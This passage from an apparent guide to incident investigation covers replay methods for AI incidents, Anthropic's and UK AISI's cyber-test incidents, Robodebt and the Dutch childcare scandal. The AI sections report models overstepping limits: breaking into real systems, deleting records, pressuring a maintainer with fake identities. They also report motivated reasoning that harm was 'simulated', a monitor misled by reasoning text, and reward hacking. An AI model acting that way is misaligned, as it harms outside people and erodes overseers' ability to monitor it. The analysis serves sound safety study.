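The other complaint is that when 19 participants share responsibility for 39 causes, nobody is really responsible. Defenders reply that investigators aim to prevent the next accident and courts can deal with blame. CAST also gives each controller a specific duty, which makes it harder for a company to shift blame onto a careless employee. This is a good answer as far as blame is concerned, and the Tempe analysis supports it, because the case against Uber's managers is much stronger after CAST than before.

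The AcciMap's 21 recommendations are arranged by level, not by how much difference each would make, which only partly helps readers decide what to do first. Investigators can rank them by returning to the counterfactual test. In Tempe, tests and simulations of Volvo's braking system provide strong evidence that leaving it on would have saved Herzberg or softened the impact. A second operator would probably have helped, though nobody can quantify how much. A state review of Uber's plans might have caught both problems or neither, depending on who read them.

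## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the model

Investigators of an AI incident can often come close to repeating it with one detail changed, which was impossible after the Tempe crash. They load the transcript into the same model up to a chosen point, edit one detail, such as the output of a tool, and let the model continue. This technique, known as **replay** or resampling, lets them run the counterfactual test as an experiment, at least for the part of an incident that happened inside the model. It can't show what a manager would have done with better information.

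### How many replays are enough

A model's responses vary between runs, so one replay is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator suspects that an ambiguous instruction led an agent to delete a customer's files. The agent deletes the files in 32 of 40 replays with the instruction and in 12 of 40 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/40) ≈ 0.096, so the 95% interval runs from about 31 to 69 points. The instruction almost certainly matters, but the deletions in the 30% of replays without it must have some other cause.

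If the agent deletes the files in 80% of replays with the instruction and in 28 of 40 without it, the difference is 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 29, so the replays don't show whether the instruction made deletion more likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%, the investigator would need about 290 replays of each version. Even then, the result would apply only to one moment in one transcript, because all the replays share everything that happened before it.

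With this many replays, another model usually has to judge whether each one ended badly. Comparisons between versions are less sensitive to the judge's mistakes than absolute rates are. If the judge misses a fifth of the deletions in both versions, true rates of 80% and 30% are measured as 64% and 24%, and the gap is still obvious. But an edit can also change how the judge scores a replay, for instance by making a harmful action sound authorised, so somebody should read a sample from each version.

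### Two diagnoses of the same incidents

The fullest published example of these methods is Anthropic's second look at its four cyber-evaluation incidents. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, which was wrong, and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access details leaked by one of them to enter a company's database.
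- An internal research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloading and deleting users' records.

The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, got only a preliminary assessment. The model had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command to do so did not work.

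In July, Anthropic diagnosed an operational failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. On that diagnosis, the main remedy is to disconnect the test machines. In September, it named two faults in the models themselves, which disconnecting the machines does not address. One was **biased reasoning**, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was **recklessness**, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

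The September diagnosis added causes but kept the original one, the open connection. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline, so the connection still passes the counterfactual test, as it did in July.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

The obvious first step is to read the chain of thought. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that there were signs of the real internet, and that uploading to the real library would be an unacceptable real-world attack. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on. A quick reader could easily take this for an honest mistake.

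Such text also misled Anthropic's monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning. When investigators removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%. This test was also a replay with one thing changed, but investigators re-ran the monitor instead of the model.

Investigators can also stop a transcript partway through, insert a question and collect many answers. Anthropic did this at many points, asking Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of the answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software more than a thousand actions later. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated throughout, so an unbiased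 reader should have become more likely to acknowledge the possibility.

But the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the company's system. It conceded every time that it had no authorisation when it was asked who exactly had granted it and what it should do if it could not point to anyone. That second question invites a concession, so the 100% rate probably reflects the wording as much as the model.

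### Showing the evidence out of context

Another test is to have the model assess the evidence without its earlier interpretation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% as real, treated 72% as part of a simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

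Some of this gap is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had read in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies did not see the prompt. Suppose this justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent outputs would bring the odds to roughly even (2^7 = 128), and 14 would bring them above 100 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The transcript has 1,881 actions. Some early confusion is therefore reasonable given the prompt, but hours of it are not, unless the model had good reason to think somebody had built a nearly perfect copy of the internet.

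The internal research model investigated whether it was in a simulation, writing roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on the question and running its own tests. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, while the model had originally judged 31% to be real. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

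### Editing the evidence

Out-of-context tests reveal a bias, but they don't show whether the bias caused the harm. For that, investigators have to change what the model sees and check whether it acts differently. Each of the three models responded to different edits:

| Model | Its stated view | Edit with little effect on its actions | Edit that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Signs that the system was real | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet: attempts by the original route fell to 0% |
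| Internal research model | The internet is a replica | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning: 14% stood down | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real: 100% stood down |
| Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | A record showing that the company was years old: 67% still engaged with it, against 69% before | An operator's note prohibiting access: 0% engaged with it |

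The results for Mythos 5 were the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. When the model saw stronger evidence of a real system just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside its test environment about 45% of the time regardless of the evidence. If a mistaken belief had been causing the behaviour, weakening the belief should have reduced it. Anthropic did find that an unambiguous statement worked, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the software instead.

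Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already described the company as real, so further proof made no difference, but a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut its engagement from 69% to 23%. A developer who applied the Mythos 5 diagnosis to Opus 4.7 would work on how well the model recognises when a situation is real, although its failure was not checking whether it had permission.

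The research model's results show why replays need a control. The model stood down within ten actions in 5.5% of unedited replays, but in 14% of replays where investigators inserted a neutral sentence into its reasoning. Some of an insertion's effect may come from interrupting the model, so 14% is the fairer baseline for the sentence about a real target. The 5.5% rate also suggests that the model's decision to stop in the original run was lucky. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each group of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would have been only about 43% (1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43). If the chances were not independent, it might never have stopped.

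Anthropic also tested whether the model was stuck because it could not give up. When the instructions said that it could end a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay soon after losing its target. The lack of an option to quit therefore looks like an important contributing factor, which a developer can easily fix.

The timing of reminders also mattered. When Mythos 5 was reminded that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models. The effect is a problem for anyone who relies on instructions given at the start of a run that lasts 10 to 34 hours.

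Replays have limits. They begin with a transcript in which the model has often already misbehaved, so some of its later behavior may just continue the pattern. Another model usually has to simulate the tools' responses, because investigators can't let an attack proceed on the real internet. Replaying also requires access to the exact model, which outsiders rarely have.

### Reading the model's internal activity

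As a model processes each piece of text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Anthropic used one tool that turns these into a paragraph of ordinary language and another that scores how closely they resemble the activations that normally precede a given word. The first tool's output indicated that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation. With the second tool, Anthropic found signs of uncertainty slightly more often than in comparison text (11.6% against 8.2%).

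These results are weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and the second works only with single words. The first tool's description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may only reflect what the model was writing. Anthropic treats this part of the analysis as inconclusive, and the revised diagnosis does not depend on it.

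Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays and activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That seems a little odd, since the original mistake in this investigation was accepting the model's account. The stronger argument for the new diagnosis is that several imperfect methods agreed.

### The UK institute's incident

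The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

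Willison thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but they were present in all the runs, and most runs went as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected, while GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs were not fully independent, but the difference still suggests that the choice of model mattered.

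AISI's August report named four factors, mostly about the task and its setting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes replays that bear on some of them. Long runs contain more text than a model can handle at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools.

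| Factor named in August | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent pursued its goal persistently | It continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications |
| The task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes made it seem impossible to solve within its scope | Some runs went wrong even with the correct instructions, so this cannot be the whole explanation |
| Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs live | The agents could not have reached outsiders without a connection |
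| Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet this way or deceive people | Adding an explicit order not to attack reduced continued attacks from 25 of 25 replays to 3 of 25 |

A model that stopped one time in ten would still produce 25 out of 25 about 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07), so the result doesn't prove that the model never stops. The fall to three is far too large to be chance. It makes the missing instruction look more important than it did in August, but three attacks despite a written order are still worrying.

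In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional scenario. In the October replays, Järviniemi and colleagues found that after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered a direct question by saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the main explanation. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion about its own incident.

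In Anthropic's replays, one plain statement that the system was real was enough to stop the original plan. In the UK replays, stopping it took an order, and even that sometimes failed. The position of the text may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output and the UK researchers put theirs in a long summary.

The researchers also collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5's most common one was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers' projects have one too. All the invalid arguments favoured a simulation, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of motivated reasoning. Some imbalance would be expected anyway, because the models had plenty of valid evidence that the maintainer was real and didn't need invalid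 arguments for it. The replays gave stronger evidence of motivated reasoning. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though a separate model judged that new evidence pointed against any link to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and for a link in only one.

Mythos 5's own summary had called real people "personas" and used the word "sim", but the researchers replaced this with neutral language in every experiment. This limits what the replays can show about the original incident, because the model may have misled itself by writing down a guess in one summary and later reading it as a fact. Comparing replays that use the original summary with replays that use the neutral one would test this. The same problem could affect any agent that works from its own notes.

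### Do newer models behave better?

Replaying an incident with a different model is quick, but the new model starts from decisions it might never have made. The results can also vary a lot between transcripts. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but it almost never declined when given the internal research model's transcript.

Anthropic and AISI therefore built new simulated exercises and ran models through them from the beginning. Anthropic used 150 runs of an exercise that had no legitimate solution and counted the runs with any severely harmful action, including faking an identity. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

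| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both exercises. But Opus 5's rate is about 30 times higher in Anthropic's exercise than in AISI's, so neither figure shows how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that its rates are probably inflated because the model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack.

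In Anthropic's exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than both newer models, so the results don't show steady improvement either. Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a trend. Older models may also have been less able to carry out an attack. When Opus 4.8 did not complete one in the UK exercise, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas the reasoning of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was mainly that attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

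AISI's exercise also covered OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 also never attempted it. The problem is therefore not confined to one company's training.

### When the model recognises a test

A model that detects something artificial about its situation can distort these figures in either direction. The test overstates the danger if the model attacks only because it infers that its targets are fake, and understates it if the model holds back because it infers that its behaviour is being tested.

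Both problems appeared in 2026. In every harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model had treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake, and this time it was right. In 89% of the UK runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main incident replays. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, so their better results might reflect better recognition of tests.

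XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing on whether improved training or test awareness explains the newer models' behaviour. The published experiments cannot show which explanation is correct. Researchers could vary how obvious the test is and measure whether the rate of harmful behaviour changes. If a model behaves well only when the test is obvious, that would point to test awareness.

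Bad behaviour in a simulation still matters when the model said it was in one, because models can say this in real settings too. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding of signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

### Searching the training record

Replays can show that a model reasons badly under certain conditions, but not how it came to do so. To investigate this, Anthropic searched its records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and gets rewards for success. If these rewards had encouraged biased reasoning, Anthropic expected to see it become more common as training went on.

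Mythos 5 made excuses for bad behaviour less often as training went on. A classifier flagged mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late. In about 0.025% of all episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the task was a simulation. These cases clustered in a group of flawed computer-use tasks, some of which had no proper solution, and they also became rarer. The declines make it less likely that training directly rewarded the behaviour, but a small number of rewarded cases could still have taught the model a habit that appeared only in harder situations.

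Anthropic's best evidence about training comes from comparing two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with deliberately impossible tasks and one without. The model earned a reward on these tasks only by accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

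To test this, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the copy with the extra tasks 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This test is close to a replay of training. It shows that such tasks help, but not how much harm removing them did, because the new set was broader than the old one. The released version's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which could plausibly make a model less inclined to check its assumptions.

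Biased reasoning doesn't explain everything either. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale, yet it took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in Anthropic's exercise. Another possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is graded. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to do this, and it carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of simulated runs. None of the eight ordinary models ever did so. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

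Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause. Given the evidence, that conclusion is more useful than a confident answer would have been. The released model probably resulted from several training choices, and testing every combination would require training a large model many times.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

Anthropic replayed only a few moments from transcripts of more than a thousand actions. Researchers have tried to automate the choice of which moments to replay, particularly for systems in which several agents work together and each may have contributed to a failure.

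The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the counterfactual test to a transcript. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a baseline for later work but a poor guide to current systems.

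An investigator can use even an unreliable method by checking its suggestions with replays. Suppose a model proposes five candidate steps. The investigator replaces each in turn with a correct action, runs 40 replays, and keeps the candidates whose replacement substantially reduces the failure rate. A wrong suggestion then uses some computing time but doesn't end up in the report as a cause. But if the method leaves out the decisive step, replaying the five candidates won't reveal it.

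Some failures have no single decisive step. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30, committed to its plan at about action 67 and published the software around action 1,400. A correct decision at any of these points might have prevented the break-in that followed. Under the benchmark's definition, the earliest would be the decisive step, but a developer deciding where to put a safeguard may care more about the last point where the model could still have been stopped.

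## Studying slow harms that have no single accident

Investigators of a crash or a break-in can start from the event itself. Other harms build up over months or years across many people, and each person's case looks too small or ordinary to investigate. From 2015 to 2019, in a programme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used an unlawful calculation to claim that people on benefits owed it money. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The average refund was just under A$2,000, and few incident teams would open an inquiry into a single wrong bill of that size.

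Several people died by suicide after the government raised these debts against them, but their deaths did not lead to a review of the whole programme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials may have reviewed the deaths one at a time. In one such review, they superficially checked whether staff had followed procedure, which would not reveal harm caused by the procedure itself.

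In an in-depth case study, investigators try to explain a whole programme rather than one decision within it. They test several possible explanations against documents, interviews and data.

### Defining and choosing the case

Investigators have to decide which period, people and decisions belong to the case. An inquiry into Robodebt that started in September 2016, when the online system went into full use, would find that the system sometimes deleted income people had declared and occasionally went down. Fixing these faults would have left the unlawful calculation in place. Government lawyers had questioned that calculation in 2014, so an inquiry would have to go back at least that far to find out why nobody acted on their concerns.

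The best case to study depends on what investigators want to learn. A typical case, such as a recipient with an average debt, shows how the harm usually happens. An extreme case, such as Robodebt itself, leaves more evidence, but some of its causes may be unique to it. A case that contradicts a theory can show what the theory leaves out. If the theory is that long hours with a chat assistant make isolated people ill, an isolated person who used one all day and stayed well is also worth studying.

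Investigators who study only harmful cases will find factors that are just as common where nothing went wrong. Before Robodebt, the department had matched benefit records against tax data for years, but its staff reviewed only about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient, and if necessary the employer, before claiming a debt. Data matching alone therefore can't explain the harm. Comparing the two periods doesn't isolate a single cause, though, because the government changed several things at once, including the number of cases and who had the burden of proof.

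Documents show what people decided and when, interviews help to explain why, and data show how many people the decisions affected. Each source can correct the others. For example, three officials told the royal commission, the public inquiry into Robodebt, that they had not known about the calculation before January 2017. The commission rejected this because all three had attended a presentation in March 2016 whose slides described the calculation.

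### What a piece of evidence is worth

Investigators use **process tracing** to test rival explanations of a single case by working out what evidence each would have left behind. They should write down the explanations and the evidence they expect from each before searching the files, because hindsight bias otherwise makes it easy to read whatever they find as support for the explanation they favour.

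Suppose a city's software has wrongly rejected thousands of benefit applications over a year. One explanation is that managers knew before launch that it was unreliable. Alternatively, nobody tested it, or testers found the problem and never told the managers. The investigators give the first explanation a 30% chance, then look for an email in which a manager discusses the failed test. They estimate a 40% chance that such an email exists if managers knew, since they might have discussed the test only in person, and a 2% chance if they did not, since an email could be misdated or refer to another version.

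Bayes' rule gives the new probability. If the investigators find the email, it is (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.134, or about 90%. If a thorough search finds nothing, it is (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.866, or about 21%. The email would be strong evidence that managers knew, but its absence changes little, because managers who knew would often have left no email. If the search would find only half of such emails, finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 26%.

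The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of evidence. The probabilities in this table are made up, and each row starts from 30%.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Probability if managers knew | Probability if they did not | Result if found | Result if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Managers were under pressure to launch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop test | Managers could open the test results before launch | 0.95 | 0.5 | 45% | 4% |
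| Smoking gun | A manager's email about the failed test | 0.4 | 0.02 | 90% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | An entry about the failed test in full minutes of the managers' launch meeting | 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | 2% |

Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing one supports it only weakly. Doubly decisive evidence, which confirms one explanation and rules out the others, is rare, partly because few organisations keep minutes complete enough to provide it.

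The probabilities are judgements, and two investigators may well choose different ones, but writing them down shows where they disagree. Counting the same evidence twice is a more serious problem. A second, independent email of the same strength would raise the probability from 90% to over 99%, but a forwarded copy of the first email should not raise it at all.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning. The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had only annual earnings from the tax office, so it often divided them evenly across the period the employer had given, which could be the whole year. An expert who reported to the royal commission explained in The Conversation that averaging suits people with steady earnings but not casual workers, and especially not students, whose academic year does not match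 the tax year.

Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual earnings are A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights with no work. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (a made-up rule), the department would claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even if the person had reported everything correctly.

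The department asked people to explain such discrepancies, sometimes from five years earlier, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt. According to the royal commission's overview, republished as Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government planned to review 866,857 discrepancies and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Besides the refunds, the government wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

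Many people noticed the problem:

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might be unlawful | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Work on the proposal sped up |
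| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | A manager stopped the briefing to the head of the department |
| December 2016 | The main council of welfare charities wrote to the minister about wrong debts | The minister improved parts of the process but kept averaging |
| January 2017 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of the department | The head did not engage with her concerns |
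| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman investigated | Officials withheld the 2014 advice, then gave a false explanation of it |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled averaging unlawful in one person's case | The department did not appeal, and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging impermissible | Nobody had it finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

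The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 is an example of counting evidence twice. It accepted that the system followed the law, partly because Social Services had assured the Ombudsman that it did. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the system was lawful. This added no evidence, since a more trusted source was only repeating the department's own assurance.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the scheme to a drive for savings, a rushed timetable and a culture in which officials feared delivering bad news. It also found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, and it made 57 recommendations. The scheme was expected to save A$4.8 billion but cost the government about A$565 million more than it recovered.

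It is harder to settle whether officials misunderstood the law or deliberately hid the problem. The royal commission found "dishonesty and collusion" and referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct. One misled Social Services in 2015 about the use of averaging, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

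The removal of averaging from the Cabinet proposal can be much stronger evidence of a cover-up against some officials than against others. Both inquiries accepted that two of the officials who worked on the proposal honestly thought averaging was nothing new. Officials who believed that might well have made the edit innocently, but someone who understood the legal objection would have found it much harder to justify. The agency quoted a judge's remark that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. For Robodebt, it makes more sense to ask which explanation fits each decision, because the answer differs.

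The inquiries also disagreed about Morrison. The royal commission held that he should have asked why a legal obstacle had disappeared from the proposal. The agency thought he could reasonably trust his officials, because this was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget. The two inquiries differed mainly over what a competent minister would have noticed, and more documents might not resolve that disagreement.

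The agency also applied a counterfactual test and concluded that, if there had been competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision, Robodebt would very likely not have gone ahead without a change in the law. What happened to the 2018 advice suggests that obtaining an opinion isn't enough. The agency's proposed safeguard is more convincing because it would require officials to attach the opinion to the papers ministers receive.

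Robodebt is still instructive for AI because its flaw was easy to understand. Anybody with a year's payslips could find it, yet the government took about five years to stop the scheme after the first legal warning. Making decisions easier to explain would not have helped much, because officials already had an explanation of the flaw and ignored it. Investigators of machine learning systems may face the same institutional problems, along with errors that are harder to demonstrate.

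### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office stopped their childcare benefits and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one family whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, partly because of penalties for late payment.

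Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the scores were high. NL Times (2020) reported that, outside the model, the tax office also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion.

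But an inquiry that examined only the model would miss the repayment rule that made its errors so expensive. Under that rule, parents who made small mistakes could have faced ruinous demands even with a fairer model, though the tax office might have picked different parents. Proportionate repayments would have made the debts far smaller, but a biased model would still have discriminated.

Dutch officials treated the warnings much as Australian officials had. In 2017, the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, and a legal adviser at the tax office, Sandra Palmen, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers set the memo aside. A later committee led by former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that parents were not entitled to compensation because the tax office had acted within the law. In DutchNews' *Renske Leijten*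 (2020), Leijten, a member of parliament, argued that such official inquiries were too narrow and designed to minimise liability.

Parliament's own inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a role, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service later tried to explain how this could have happened. Its main conclusion, in *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), is that all three branches of government were blind to how they treated people. That is a fair moral judgement but a weak causal explanation, since almost any outcome would fit it.

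Some of the committee's narrower findings are easier to test. Lawmakers had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes. Agencies also justified fraud checks in business cases by the benefits they expected to recover, which gave them a reason to keep looking where there was no fraud. If that incentive mattered, agencies with larger recovery targets should have accused more people on thinner evidence. The committee warned that the underlying patterns persist.

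The number of victims is now in dispute. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites seven sources who told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of those people were not victims. These parents qualified because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter. Officials had records of the letters, but ministers assumed the records were incomplete and barred staff from using them. In 2026, government auditors confirmed that the records were accurate.

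The ministry responded that nobody could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. But a random sample would be enough for an estimate. If 45% of 400 randomly chosen recipients had received letters, the true share would probably lie between 40% and 50%. Even so, a letter wouldn't show that a parent had suffered no injustice, because parents who got one could also have had to repay far too much over a small mistake.

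DutchNews reported that over 1,600 children were taken from affected families in one article and 3,104 in another. Neither figure is a measure of how many removals the scandal caused, since some families would have lost custody anyway. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the affected families with similar families whom the tax office had not accused.

Palmen, whose memo led to no action in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of redress. In September 2026 she told parliament that one foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675 a month to make every eligible victim an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

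### Did the chatbot cause it?

Investigators could check a debt raised by Robodebt against payslips, but they have no comparable test for whether long conversations with chat assistants harm vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental health crises, which is alarming, but they were looking for people in crisis, so these cases alone don't show that the conversations caused the harm.

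Even a detailed individual case can be hard to settle. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If this is accurate, he was already vulnerable, but ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death.

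Companies' data show how many people might be at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that roughly one in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Neither company's figures measure how many people got worse because of a conversation.

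Coincidence alone would produce many cases. About 25 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, 800 million users would have 200,000 first episodes a year even if chat assistants had no effect, and many of those people would have been talking to one shortly before. The number of case reports is therefore very weak evidence that assistants contribute to psychosis. The details of a case can be stronger evidence, for instance if a delusion began with an idea that the assistant introduced.

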